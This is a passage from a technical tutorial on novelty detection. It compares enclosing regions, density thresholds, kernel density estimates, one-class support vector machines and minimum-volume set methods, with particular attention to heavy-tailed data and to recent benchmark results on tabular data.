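| 100 | 2.7 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 918 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 9,184 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 918,000 |

For Cauchy data, a larger sample makes the enclosing region less informative. If a faulty sensor reads 500, the reading falls inside the enclosing interval 47% of the time with 1,000 training inputs and 99.8% of the time with 10,000. The extra data reduce the false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.02%, but the detector almost always misses the fault. The centre of the ball is also unreliable. If the extremes of a sample are −300 and 900, the centre is 300, although about half of the inputs lie within 1 of zero.

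Researchers still develop methods that enclose the data in a ball, and some now use several balls, as in *A Mathematical Optimization Approach to Multisphere Support Vector Data Description* (2025). Several balls can fit data that form separate clusters. They also bring back the choice between enclosing too much and enclosing too little, because with as many balls as training inputs, each ball can shrink to a single point.

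### The convex hull

A tighter simple shape is the convex hull, the smallest region that contains the data and the straight line between any two of its own points. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the data. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that in many dimensions the convex hull leaves out almost all new normal inputs.

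A theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball shows how many are needed to enclose a new one. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the convex hull of N earlier points tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, this boundary is about 10¹³ points. Data that lie on a curve have the same problem, because the number of points needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve.

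Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images. They used a trained network to compute 512 features of each image, picked 30 at random, and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the hull of a million training images contained only 1% of the test images. When they used 10 features instead of 30, it contained 90%. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all test images fall outside the hull even in a space of 64 features that the models learned.

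A detector that refused everything outside the hull, the smallest convex region containing the images, would therefore refuse 99% of normal inputs on ImageNet with 30 features. The smallest ball around the same million images would refuse, on average, at most 31 normal inputs in a million. Balestriero and colleagues add that networks classify these images well even though nearly all of them lie outside the hull, so lying outside it is a poor reason to distrust an answer.

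A single irrelevant measurement can have the same effect in any number of dimensions. The post *conservative classifiers* gives the example of timestamped data. Every new input is later than every training input, so a detector that uses the timestamp refuses nearly everything. A designer can fix this by leaving the timestamp out, but has to notice it first.

### The support of the distribution

The region described so far encloses a sample, so it changes with each new draw. Enclosing the distribution itself would at least prevent that. This region is the distribution's *support*, which *A Plug-in Approach to Support Estimation* (Cuevas and Fraiman, 1997) defines as the smallest closed set with probability 1.

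For some distributions, the support defines normality well. If normal inputs fall evenly between 0 and 1, the support is that interval, and a detector that uses it never refuses a normal input and never accepts anything outside. But the Gaussian and Cauchy densities are positive everywhere, so their support is the whole line and the detector accepts every input. It accepts even x = 10 in the earlier example of two Gaussian classes, where the density was 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, because the support depends only on where the density is positive, not on how large it is.

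Estimating the support is nonetheless an old approach to novelty detection. Luc Devroye and Gary Wise proposed it in 1980 for detecting abnormal behaviour in a system. Their estimate is the union of balls of radius ε around the training inputs:

Ŝ = B(x₁, ε) ∪ B(x₂, ε) ∪ … ∪ B(xₙ, ε).

An input lies in this region exactly when it is within ε of a training input. The balls of radius ε around the training inputs give the region volume, which the points alone lack. Devroye and Wise proved that the estimate approaches the true support if ε shrinks at a suitable rate as the sample grows.

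Cuevas and Fraiman considered a different estimate, the set where a density estimate is above zero. If the density estimate is a sum of Gaussian bumps, this set is the whole space, which they call "useless", so they cut the density estimate at a small positive level that falls to zero as the sample grows. Their results assume a bounded support, and even then, how fast the error shrinks depends on how the density behaves at the edge. If the density stays above some positive value up to the boundary, the error in volume can shrink almost as fast as the error of the density estimate. If it falls to zero linearly, the guaranteed rate drops to roughly the square root of that, because wide regions of low probability contribute too few inputs to the sample.

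### Islands in the tail

When data are heavy-tailed, the union of balls around the inputs breaks into separate pieces. In *Crackle*, Adler, Bobrowski and Weinberger (2013) studied the shape of this union for balls of radius 1. Near the centre, the inputs are so dense that the balls form a solid core. For Gaussian data, hardly any inputs lie outside this core. For data whose density falls as a power of the distance, as the Cauchy density does, isolated pieces remain far beyond the core, and a larger sample does not remove them. *Functional strong law of large numbers for Betti numbers in the tail* (2021) illustrates the effect with 100 points on a circle and balls of radius 0.2. When Cauchy noise displaces the points, the union gains two stray pieces and a false loop away from the circle.

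For example, consider a detector that accepts any input within a ball of radius 1 around one of its n training inputs, where normal inputs follow a Cauchy distribution on a line. It refuses a new normal input with probability about 1/√(2n), and the balls cover a total length of about 2√(2n). For n = 1,000, it refuses 2.2% of normal inputs and accepts a total length of about 89. This is much shorter than a single interval enclosing the data, which may be more than 1,000 long, but the level set with the same false alarm rate is only 57 long.

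Much of the excess lies in isolated pieces whose positions would change with a new sample from the same distribution. If one training input happens to be 700, the detector accepts everything from 699 to 701 but refuses 690 and 710, which are about as common.

The islands disappear if the designer keeps only the balls whose centres have enough neighbours. *DBSCAN* (2017), a study of a widely used clustering algorithm, shows that the algorithm applies this rule in a simplified setting, and that the remaining balls estimate a level set {x : p(x) ≥ λ} instead of the support.

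### What it costs to leave out the tail

The designer can avoid this problem by leaving some of the probability outside the region, either by choosing the fraction α to leave out or by setting a density threshold λ. Each choice determines the other when the density has no flat stretches. For the Gaussian and Cauchy distributions, the smallest regions are intervals centred on zero. The last two columns below give the missed novelty rate if novel inputs are spread evenly between −1,000 and 1,000.

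| Normal inputs kept | Gaussian interval | Cauchy interval | Novel inputs missed, Gaussian | Novel inputs missed, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | ±1.96 | ±12.7 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 99% | ±2.58 | ±63.7 | 0.3% | 6.4% |
| 99.9% | ±3.29 | ±637 | 0.3% | 64% |

These intervals are properties of the distribution, so they do not grow with the sample. More data only make the estimates of their ends more accurate, whereas the enclosing interval widens without limit as the sample grows.

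The drawback is that the detector refuses some normal inputs, and when the tails are heavy, refusing fewer requires a much larger region. Raising the share of normal inputs accepted from 95% to 99.9% makes the Gaussian interval 68% longer and the Cauchy interval 50 times as long. A false alarm rate of one in a thousand adds very few missed novelties when the data are Gaussian, but when they are Cauchy, the detector accepts nearly two thirds of the novel inputs.

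The difference also appears when both distributions have the same threshold. At λ = 0.01, the Gaussian interval is ±2.72 and excludes 0.7% of normal inputs, while the Cauchy interval is ±5.55 and excludes about 11%. To reduce false alarms from 1% to 0.1%, the designer has to lower λ by a factor of about 8 for the Gaussian but by a factor of 100 for the Cauchy, from 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.9 × 10⁻⁷. Densities that low are hard to estimate because a Cauchy sample of 1,000 contains on average only one input beyond ±637.

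A wrong guess about the tail can therefore make the detector refuse many more inputs than intended. If a designer assumes that inputs are Gaussian and sets λ to 0.058 to refuse 5% of them, but the inputs are Cauchy, the detector refuses 28%.

### A guarantee from the mean and covariance

Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and Jordan (2002), in *Robust Novelty Detection with Single-Class MPM*, derive a boundary that is safe whatever the shape of the tails. It needs only the mean and the covariance matrix, which holds the variances of the measurements and the covariances between them. MPM stands for "minimax probability machine", because the method minimises the false alarm rate under the worst distribution with this mean and covariance.

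The one-dimensional version takes a few lines. Let Y have mean 0 and variance 1. For any k and u above zero, Y can reach k only if (Y + u)² reaches (k + u)², so

P(Y ≥ k) ≤ E[(Y + u)²] / (k + u)² = (1 + u²) / (k + u)².

The right-hand side is smallest at u = 1/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²). Setting this equal to α gives

k = √((1 − α)/α).

A boundary 9.95 standard deviations above the mean has a false alarm rate of at most 1% for every distribution with a finite variance. If the inputs are known to be Gaussian, 2.33 standard deviations are enough. For a limit of 0.1%, the distances are 31.6 and 3.09 standard deviations.

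No smaller k would work, because the guarantee has to cover variables like one that equals 9.95 with probability 1% and −0.1005 otherwise. This variable has mean 0 and variance 1, and any boundary below 9.95 refuses at least 1% of its values.

When there are several measurements, Lanckriet and colleagues apply the result to a weighted sum of them. They accept every input on one side of a flat boundary, which they place as far from the origin as the guarantee allows, measuring distance relative to the covariance. The same method can produce curved regions by using a kernel, a function that implicitly maps inputs into another space.

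The mean and covariance are usually estimates, however, and errors in them move the boundary. If the mean may be wrong by ν standard deviations, k has to increase by ν. To allow for errors in the covariance, the method adds a constant to every variance. Without this constant, the detector refused a large share of normal inputs in the experiments.

Lanckriet and colleagues set ν to zero and tested the method on both classes of four datasets, training on 80% of one class at a time and averaging over 30 random splits. The measured false alarm rate stayed within the guarantee on every dataset except sonar. It was 5.9% for one breast cancer class, where the guarantee was at most 20%, but 17.3% for one sonar class, where the guarantee was at most 5%. The theorem is exact, so the sonar result shows how far estimation errors can push the false alarm rate above the guarantee.

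The Cauchy distribution has no mean and infinite variance, so it has no finite standard deviation to estimate. A standard deviation can still be computed from any sample, but it does not converge as the sample grows. A largest value of 918 among 1,000 draws is enough on its own to bring the standard deviation to about 29, and a largest value of 918,000 among a million draws brings it to about 918. A boundary at 9.95 standard deviations therefore moves outwards as the sample grows, just as the enclosing ball did.

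### When measurements have a limit

One objection is that real measurements are bounded. A sensor whose scale ends at 1,000 cannot read 918,000. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010) discuss this objection in *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* with two examples: a common file system allows no file larger than 4 gigabytes, and a reinsurance contract limits what an insurer can lose in a single event. With such limits, neither file sizes nor losses can have a heavy tail in the strict sense.

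Their answer depends on how the limit compares with the sample size. The chance that at least one of n draws exceeds the limit M is at most nP(|X| > M). When this product is close to zero, the bounded sample is almost certainly identical to an unbounded one, and they call the truncation soft. When the product is large, they call it hard. They show that sums of softly truncated values behave as if there were no limit, while sums of hard-truncated values behave like those of a light-tailed variable.

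The first half of this argument applies to an enclosing region as much as to a sum. If Cauchy inputs are limited to ±1,000,000, a sample of 1,000 contains on average 0.0006 values that the limit would change, so the enclosing interval is as long and as erratic as it would be without the limit. A sample of a billion contains about 637 such values, and by then the interval has stopped growing, but only because it covers the entire range of possible measurements.

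A limit on the data's values makes the support bounded, but the support can still be too wide to identify unfamiliar inputs. On a machine where most files take up a few kilobytes, a file of 3.9 gigabytes is within the allowed range, so a detector based on that range accepts it. Pixel values also have fixed limits, so all possible images fit in a box. If each pixel is black in at least one training image and white in another, the smallest box around the training images is that entire box, and a detector based on it accepts every image.

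### Taking logarithms

Taking logarithms compresses a heavy tail. The logarithm of the largest absolute value has a median of 6.8 among 1,000 Cauchy draws and 13.7 among a million. With this increase in sample size, the radius of the enclosing region doubles on the log scale, compared with a thousandfold increase on the original scale.

Even after taking logarithms, the region that encloses the data still grows with the sample, and the support is still the whole line. Isolated pieces also remain, because the logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, and Adler and colleagues found isolated pieces for exponential data as well. In an exponential tail with a mean of 1, the two largest values are more than 2 apart about 13.5% of the time, however large the sample is, and balls of radius 1 around them then leave a gap.

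The logarithm also changes which inputs count as extreme, because it stretches the region near zero as much as it compresses the tail. With α = 5%, the smallest region for the logarithm of |x| contains absolute values from 0.039 to 25.5, so the classifier refuses inputs very close to zero, where the density of the original measurement is highest. This may be right for a quantity such as a concentration, where a value a thousand times too small is as suspicious as one a thousand times too large, but it makes little sense for a measurement error, where zero is the ideal result. The choice of coordinates amounts to an assumption about novel inputs, and that assumption must be plausible to justify a logarithm, even if the logarithm shortens the tail.

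### Rare inputs that belong

With heavy-tailed data, extreme inputs occur regularly in normal operation, but a density threshold refuses them. They may also be the most important inputs, as when an insurer wants to assess its largest claims. Tax and Duin acknowledge that allowing some training inputs to lie outside the ball makes it less sensitive to noise but "may also remove valuable objects".

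The objection is correct about what a refusal means. Suppose 1% of inputs are novel and spread evenly between −1,000 and 1,000, while the rest follow the Cauchy distribution. By Bayes' theorem, a reading of 50 then has only about a 4% chance of being novel, although it lies far outside the 95% interval of ±12.7. An input is more likely to be novel than normal only beyond about ±250. If the normal inputs were Gaussian, a reading of 50 would almost certainly be novel.

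Refusing the reading can still be sensible. Of 1,000 training inputs, about 50 lie beyond ±12.7, scattered over a range of many hundreds, so the classifier has very few examples near a reading of 50. A person who receives the refused input can conclude that the classifier has little experience with inputs like it, but not that the sensor is faulty.

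## Learning the region from a finite sample

A density threshold excludes the sparse tail that makes an enclosing region unstable. But it requires the input density p(x), and in practice the designer has only a sample. The designer can estimate the density everywhere and threshold the estimate at λ, or learn the region's boundary directly without estimating the density elsewhere.

### Kernel density estimation

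Kernel density estimation is the modern name for the Parzen windows that Bishop used. For n training inputs with d measurements each, the average of the bumps is

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ (1/hᵈ) K(‖x − xᵢ‖/h).

K is the shape of the bump, usually a Gaussian, and the *bandwidth* h sets its width. For example, with training inputs at 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 6 and h = 0.5, the density estimate at 2.5 is 0.355. The bump centered at 2.5 contributes its full height, the bumps at 2 and 3 contribute less, and those at 1 and 6 contribute almost nothing.

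| Bandwidth h | Estimate at 2.5 | Estimate at 4.5 | Estimate at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | practically 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.355 | 0.0036 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.247 | 0.066 | 0.081 |

With λ = 0.05, a detector using h = 0.5 refuses an input at 4.5, but one using h = 1 accepts it. At h = 0.1 the estimate is a row of spikes, and the detector accepts only inputs within about 0.25 of a training input. *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (Silverman, 1986) shows the same effect with seven points. As h approaches zero, only the spikes remain, and as h grows, all detail disappears, real or not.

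For one measurement and Gaussian bumps, the expected squared error at x is approximately

¼ h⁴ p″(x)² + 0.28 p(x)/(nh).

The first term comes from blurring, which flattens peaks and fills in valleys, and it grows with h. The second comes from random variation in the sample and shrinks as h grows. *Density Estimation*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, adds up this error over all x and finds the bandwidth that minimizes the total. For Gaussian data with standard deviation σ, that bandwidth is h = 1.06 σ n^(−1/5), or 0.27 for 1,000 draws from a standard Gaussian.

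When the shape of the density is unknown, the notes recommend cross-validation, which leaves out each training input in turn and uses the left-out inputs to estimate the squared error of each candidate bandwidth. This method fails if several training inputs are identical, as often happens with rounded measurements, because it then chooses a bandwidth of zero. Silverman's rule of thumb, a simple formula that assumes a Gaussian density, works better than that assumption suggests. Barnard and a co-author compared it with other standard bandwidth rules on a range of pattern-recognition tasks and found it consistently competitive in most tasks and dimensions.

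### Errors where the threshold lies

All these rules minimise an error summed over the whole density, and most of that sum comes from the centre. The threshold lies in the tail. For 1,000 draws from a standard Gaussian and h = 0.27, both kinds of error can be calculated exactly:

| Position x | True density | Average error of the estimate | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | −3% | 4% |
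| 1.96 | 0.058 | +10% | 13% |
| 2.58 | 0.014 | +20% | 28% |
| 3.29 | 0.0018 | +38% | 84% |

On average, 210 training inputs lie within h of zero, but only one lies within h of 3.29, the boundary for a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The estimate at that boundary therefore depends mostly on whether the sample happens to include a single nearby input.

Each training input also contributes about 0.4/(nh) to the estimate at its own position, which is 0.0015 here. If λ is lower than that, the region includes every training input, however isolated, with an island of accepted values around it. With heavy-tailed data, no sensible bandwidth avoids this. For Cauchy data and α = 1%, λ is 7.9 × 10⁻⁵, so with 1,000 inputs the islands disappear only if h is above 5. A bandwidth that large would blur the centre of the distribution, where half of all inputs lie within 1 of zero.

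Silverman shows the same conflict in the lengths of 86 spells of psychiatric treatment, which range from 1 to 737 days. A bandwidth of 20 days leaves the right-hand tail noisy. A bandwidth of 60 days still leaves a slight bump in the tail and makes the main peak too wide. Adaptive methods use larger bandwidths where inputs are sparse, but the designer must then choose many bandwidths instead of one.

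### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture replaces the n identical bumps with a few Gaussians whose weights, centres and shapes all come from the data:

p̂(x) = Σ wⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ).

The usual fitting procedure alternates between calculating the probability that each component produced each training input and using those probabilities to update each component's weight, mean and covariance. The detector refuses inputs with low density under the fitted mixture, or, as *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (2026) puts it, "low likelihood under an assumed distribution".

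The assumption matters most in the tail, because the fit depends mainly on inputs near the centre and the tail is extrapolated from the Gaussian formula. Suppose normal inputs follow a Laplace distribution, which consists of two exponential curves back to back, with mean 0 and variance 1. A designer fits a single Gaussian and uses its formula to place the boundary. For an intended false alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate is 6.3%, which is tolerable. For an intended rate of 1%, the actual rate is 2.6%, and for 0.1% it is 0.95%, nearly ten times the intended rate. Adding a second, wider Gaussian would help, but its width would depend on the few training inputs in the tail.

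A Gaussian mixture also has 66 parameters to fit per component when each input has ten measurements, and 1,326 when it has fifty, unless the designer restricts the shapes of the Gaussians.

### How the sample must grow with dimension

For a kernel estimate of a smooth density, the squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of inputs and d is the number of dimensions, or measurements per input. Ten times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 6.3 in one dimension but only 1.5 in 20 dimensions. *The curse of dimensionality*, a chapter of online statistics notes, uses this rate to compare sample sizes. Matching the accuracy of 100 inputs in one dimension takes about six times as many in three dimensions and over six hundred times as many in eight. By the same formula, 20 dimensions would take about 4 billion inputs.

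*Density Estimation* calls precise estimation in high dimensions "hopeless" and suggests the more modest aim of finding the regions that hold most of the probability. One way is to keep the kernel width h fixed and accept a blurred estimate. The kernel estimate then approaches the density of a normal input plus random noise of width h, and its error relative to that smoothed density falls roughly as 1/√n in any dimension. This may be enough for novelty detection, since a slightly blurred region can still exclude most novel inputs. The notes add that it is unclear how to choose h.

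### The one-class support vector machine

A density threshold uses only one contour of the density, so estimating the whole density seems wasteful. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) proposed a method that learns only the boundary. It deliberately leaves some training inputs outside, so the region it learns is closer to a level set than to the support, despite the paper's title.

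The method starts with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Here σ is the width of the kernel. Any such kernel is the inner product of two vectors Φ(x) and Φ(x′) in some high-dimensional space, and nobody needs to calculate these vectors. Since k(x, x) = 1, every Φ(x) has length 1, so all inputs land on the surface of a sphere around the origin. A flat boundary that separates most of the training inputs from the origin cuts off a cap of this sphere, and the cap corresponds to a curved region in the original space.

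If the boundary consists of the points where ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ = ρ, its distance from the origin is ρ/‖w‖. Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015), in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*, give the optimisation problem as

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ⟨w, Φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The first two terms push the boundary away from the origin. Each ξᵢ measures how far training input i falls on the wrong side, and ν, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses, sets the price of such failures. Now attach a multiplier γᵢ to the first constraint for each input and βᵢ to the second. Setting the derivatives to zero gives three conditions:

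- w = Σ γᵢ Φ(xᵢ)
- Σ γᵢ = 1
- γᵢ + βᵢ = 1/(νn), so each γᵢ lies between 0 and 1/(νn)

Substituting these back leaves a problem in the weights alone, which is to minimise ½ ΣΣ γᵢ γⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The detector then accepts x when

Σ γᵢ k(x, xᵢ) ≥ ρ.

This has the same form as a thresholded kernel density estimate, except that the bumps have unequal weights and many weights are zero. Training inputs with positive weight are called *support vectors*, and the detector can discard the others.

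The effect of ν also follows from the conditions. If a training input lies strictly outside the region, its ξᵢ is positive, so βᵢ is zero and γᵢ equals the maximum, 1/(νn). The weights add up to 1, so at most νn inputs can have the maximum weight, and therefore at most a fraction ν of the training inputs lie outside. Because no weight exceeds 1/(νn), at least νn inputs have positive weight, so at least a fraction ν are support vectors. If the data have a density, both fractions approach ν as the sample grows, provided the kernel is analytic and not constant, as the Gaussian kernel is.

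In a small sample the bound can be very loose. For inputs at 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 6, with σ = 1 and ν = 0.5, the solution gives weights of 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36 to the inputs at 1, 3 and 6, and zero to the other two. The threshold ρ is 0.365, and the accepted region runs from 1 to 3 and from 5.94 to 6. It contains all five inputs, although the bound allows up to two to fall outside. The boundary passes exactly through the inputs at 1, 3 and 6, so the detector would refuse a new input at 0.9 or 3.1.

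If ν = 1, every weight must equal 1/n, and the weighted sum is an ordinary kernel density estimate, up to a constant. With smaller values of ν, the sum still estimates the tail of the density but not the height of its peaks, which novelty detection doesn't need. Vert and Vert, whose result Thomas and colleagues use, proved that for a suitable kernel width the sum approaches a rescaled version of the true density where that density is below a certain level, and is flat where the density is above it.

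### When ν alone sets the boundary

The natural way to get a false alarm rate of α is to set ν = α. Thomas and colleagues found that this can work poorly on a finite sample. They drew 1,000 inputs from two well-separated Gaussians in the plane and looked for the smallest region holding 95% of the probability. No kernel width approximated this region well, even when they used the true region to choose the width.

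To fix this, they train with ν = 0.4, which makes the weighted sum follow the density over more of its tail, and then adjust ρ until the region accepts 95% of held-out inputs. They also average over several random splits. This method did better over a wide range of kernel widths than the standard method did at its best width. It also gives nested regions for different values of α, which the standard method does not guarantee because it solves a new problem for each ν.

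This makes the direct method much like the first route, because it fits a function that resembles the density and then chooses a threshold separately. The fitted function still has an advantage in several dimensions. With 500 inputs from two Gaussians, it matched a thresholded kernel density estimate in two and three dimensions, and its error grew much more slowly than the estimate's as the dimension rose to eight.

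### The soft ball

Tax and Duin arrived at nearly the same method by softening the smallest enclosing ball, which a single extreme input can enlarge without limit. Their *support vector data description* lets some training inputs fall outside at a price:

minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

A larger C penalises excluded inputs more heavily, and when C is at least 1 the ball encloses every training input. No solution exists when C is below 1/n. The centre is still a weighted average of the training inputs, with weights between 0 and C, and only inputs on or outside the surface have positive weight.

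A plain ball suits few datasets, so Tax and Duin replace the inner products with a kernel. With the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) is always 1, so the weights again minimise ΣΣ γᵢ γⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) and add up to 1. The two methods then have the same solution if C = 1/(νn). This is because the kernel maps all the inputs onto a sphere, and a ball cuts a sphere in a cap just as a flat boundary does. The same holds for any kernel that depends only on x − x′. With other kernels, such as polynomial ones, k(x, x) varies between inputs and the two methods generally give different regions.

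Tax and Duin also note that a very narrow kernel makes every training input a support vector with equal weight, which is the Parzen estimate, while a very wide one gives the plain ball. They suggest adjusting the width until the fraction of support vectors, their estimate of the false alarm rate, matches the rate the designer can accept. The missed novelty rate can't be estimated this way because the training set contains no novel inputs.

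### Postal digits

Schölkopf and colleagues tried the one-class machine on 16 × 16 pixel images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. They trained it only on zeros and tested it on all ten digits. With ν = 50%, it accepted 44% of the test zeros and no other digits. With ν = 5%, it accepted 91% of the zeros and 7% of the others.

The second setting is more useful, but it has two limits. The 5% bound applies to the training zeros, and the machine refused 9% of the 359 test zeros. That is about 32, compared with the 18 expected at a 5% rate, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The machine also accepted 7% of the 1,648 other digits in the test set, or about 115 images, so roughly a quarter of the images it accepted as zeros were other digits. This is still a good result for a method trained only on zeros, in a space of 256 measurements where the density could not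 be estimated precisely.

Researchers had long believed that the collection's test set contained mislabelled digits and badly cut images. In a second experiment, Schölkopf and colleagues looked for these errors by training the machine on the test set with ν = 5%, adding ten inputs to each image to encode its label. Among the 20 images with the lowest scores, they found digits that were very hard to assign to their labelled classes. The extra inputs were essential because a clear 3 labelled 8 is still an ordinary image with high input density, and only the combination of image and label is rare.

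### A guarantee for a finite sample

Scott and Nowak derived guarantees on the false alarm rate for new inputs and on how close the region is to the smallest possible, neither of which the bound on ν provides. The designer first fixes a collection of candidate regions, such as all unions of cells in a grid. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the n training inputs in a region is within τ of the region's true probability for every candidate at once. The designer then chooses the smallest candidate that contains at least a fraction 1 − α − τ of the training inputs.

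To prove this, let G* be the smallest candidate whose true probability is at least 1 − α. It contains at least a fraction 1 − α − τ of the training inputs, so the rule could have chosen it, and the region it did choose is no larger than G*. The chosen region also contains at least that fraction of the training inputs, so its true probability is at least 1 − α − 2τ. Both bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of the data.

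For a finite collection of M candidates, the tolerance is

τ = √((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

A grid with k cells along each of d axes has kᵈ cells, each of which can be in or out of the region, so ln M = kᵈ ln 2. With k = 15, two measurements, 10,000 training inputs and δ = 5%, τ is 0.089. A designer who aims for 80% is guaranteed only 62%. With three measurements the guarantee drops to 11%, and with four, 2τ exceeds 1, so there is no guarantee. The guarantee covers the worst case over all distributions, and actual performance is usually much better.

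The rule as stated tends to choose regions that are too small, because all of the error is in the probability. If exceeding α is unacceptable, the designer can instead require the region to contain at least a share 1 − α + τ of the training points. The true false alarm rate is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, but the region is larger. In experiments with a two-dimensional Gaussian, the compromise of setting the required share to 1 − α gave a smaller total error than the original rule.

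On a grid, the best region can be found by adding cells, starting with those that contain the most training inputs, until the region holds the required share. This is the same as thresholding a histogram, so the two approaches are equivalent here. Scott and Nowak choose the grid resolution whose region has the smallest volume after adding a penalty of 2τ. Without the penalty, a very fine grid could be chosen because it isolates each training input in its own tiny cell. They also tried regions built from decision trees, which use small cells only where the boundary needs them. With one of their penalties, the region still included small isolated cells, some with a single training input. Adding the cell's volume to the penalty removed them.

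With any method of this kind, reducing the error takes more data as the number of measurements, d, grows. For regions with reasonably smooth boundaries, the best possible error with n examples shrinks as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes four times as much data with two measurements and about 1,000 times as much with ten. The tree method comes close to this rate, with d counting only the measurements that affect the density, even if nobody knows beforehand which those are.

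### Learning against artificial points

The reduction to classification that Steinwart and colleagues analysed lets a designer use almost any existing classifier. The designer scatters artificial points evenly through a box around the training inputs, then trains a classifier to distinguish the two while refusing at most a fraction α of the training inputs. The fraction of artificial points the classifier accepts estimates the fraction of the box that the region fills, so accepting fewer of them means a smaller region. The size of the box does not affect the best region for a given α, because changing it rescales the volume fractions of all candidate regions equally.

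In high dimensions, artificial points rarely land where the data are. A ball that just fits inside a box fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 0.25% in ten and 0.0000025% in 20. Of 10,000 artificial points, about 25 land in the ball in ten dimensions and almost certainly none in 20. A classifier can then separate the artificial points from the data with a very loose boundary, and the estimated volume is zero whether the region is tight or loose.

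Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, tried two remedies. *Thinning* generates more points than needed and removes those too close together. *Manifold sampling* places points only in balls around the training inputs, with a radius equal to the average distance from a training input to its tenth nearest neighbour. They compared both with independent sampling on five datasets, aiming to accept 90% of normal inputs. Their error score is the region's volume plus 0.1 for each percentage point by which the acceptance rate falls short of 90%.

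On the dataset with 20 measurements, manifold sampling reduced the score of the two-class method from 0.174 to 0.058. Thinning also helped there, but it raised the score from 0.29 to 1.75 on breast cancer data, where some measurements take only a few values and distances between points are not very informative. A less obvious drawback of manifold sampling is that it changes the assumption about where novel inputs occur. Its points no longer follow a uniform background, so the classifier learns to separate the data from their immediate surroundings.

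The two-class method scored better than the one-class machine on four of the datasets and about the same on the fifth. A thresholded kernel density estimate did fairly well on the two-dimensional data but was "not competitive at all" on the rest.

Davenport and colleagues also measured how much the artificial points cost compared with real novel inputs. Each dataset has a second class, which played the part of the novel inputs:

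| Dataset | Measurements | Missed novelty rate, trained on artificial points | Missed novelty rate, trained on the real second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 2 | 19% | 12% |
| Thyroid | 5 | 3% | 3% |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 77% | 69% |
| Heart | 13 | 61% | 23% |
| Ringnorm | 20 | 1% | 1% |

On the thyroid and ringnorm datasets, artificial points worked as well as real examples. In the heart disease data, the novel inputs overlap with the normal ones in a particular direction, which only a classifier trained on real examples could find. The breast cancer classes overlap so much that real examples barely helped.

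### Choosing between models by volume

Each of these methods has a setting to choose, such as a bandwidth, a kernel width or a number of components. The designer can't choose it by counting errors on held-out data alone, as in ordinary classification, because the held-out data are all normal and a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on them. Instead, the designer compares models that accept the same share of held-out normal inputs and picks the one whose region has the smallest volume. If novel inputs are uniformly distributed, that model has the lowest missed novelty rate. The share has to be measured on held-out inputs because the designer would otherwise pick a model that memorises its training inputs, since its region has almost no volume.

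Thomas and colleagues choose the kernel width this way. They measure the volume at ten target probabilities between 91% and 99% and pick the width with the smallest area under the resulting curve, so the choice does not depend on a single boundary. They estimate volume with uniform points, but advise against this when inputs have more than about ten measurements, for the same reason that artificial points fail. *Novelty Detection Model Selection Using Volume Estimation* (2005) instead uses a randomised algorithm whose number of calls to the model grows only polynomially with dimension. In its experiments, the criterion selected the best models both within one type and across types. However, estimating volume more accurately does not correct a wrong choice of background distribution.

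### Recent comparisons on tabular data

These methods are decades old, but researchers still use them as baselines on tabular data, where each input is a row of measurements. Most recent comparisons report the AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen normal input as more normal than a randomly chosen novel one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared 14 methods on the 47 tabular datasets in the standard ADBench collection. They trained each method on half of the normal inputs and tested it on the other half plus all the anomalies. Thresholding a density estimated by a neural network gave the best average score, 0.858. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around an input with that around its neighbours, scored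 0.817. The isolation forest, which counts how many random splits it takes to separate an input from the others, scored 0.801. The one-class support vector machine scored 0.656 and ranked about tenth on average.

Kim and colleagues ran each method on all 47 datasets with the single setting that gave it the best average result. This may understate the one-class machine's performance, because its results depend heavily on the kernel width, as Thomas and colleagues stress, and the best width can differ between datasets.

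Results for the same method also vary widely between datasets. In *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026), the one-class machine scored 0.607 on records of a bank's marketing campaign, below all seven other methods, but 0.983 on a second dataset, where it beat the isolation forest. On a dataset called yeast, Kim and colleagues found that most methods scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rank anomalies as more normal than the normal inputs, and no choice of λ can correct that ranking.

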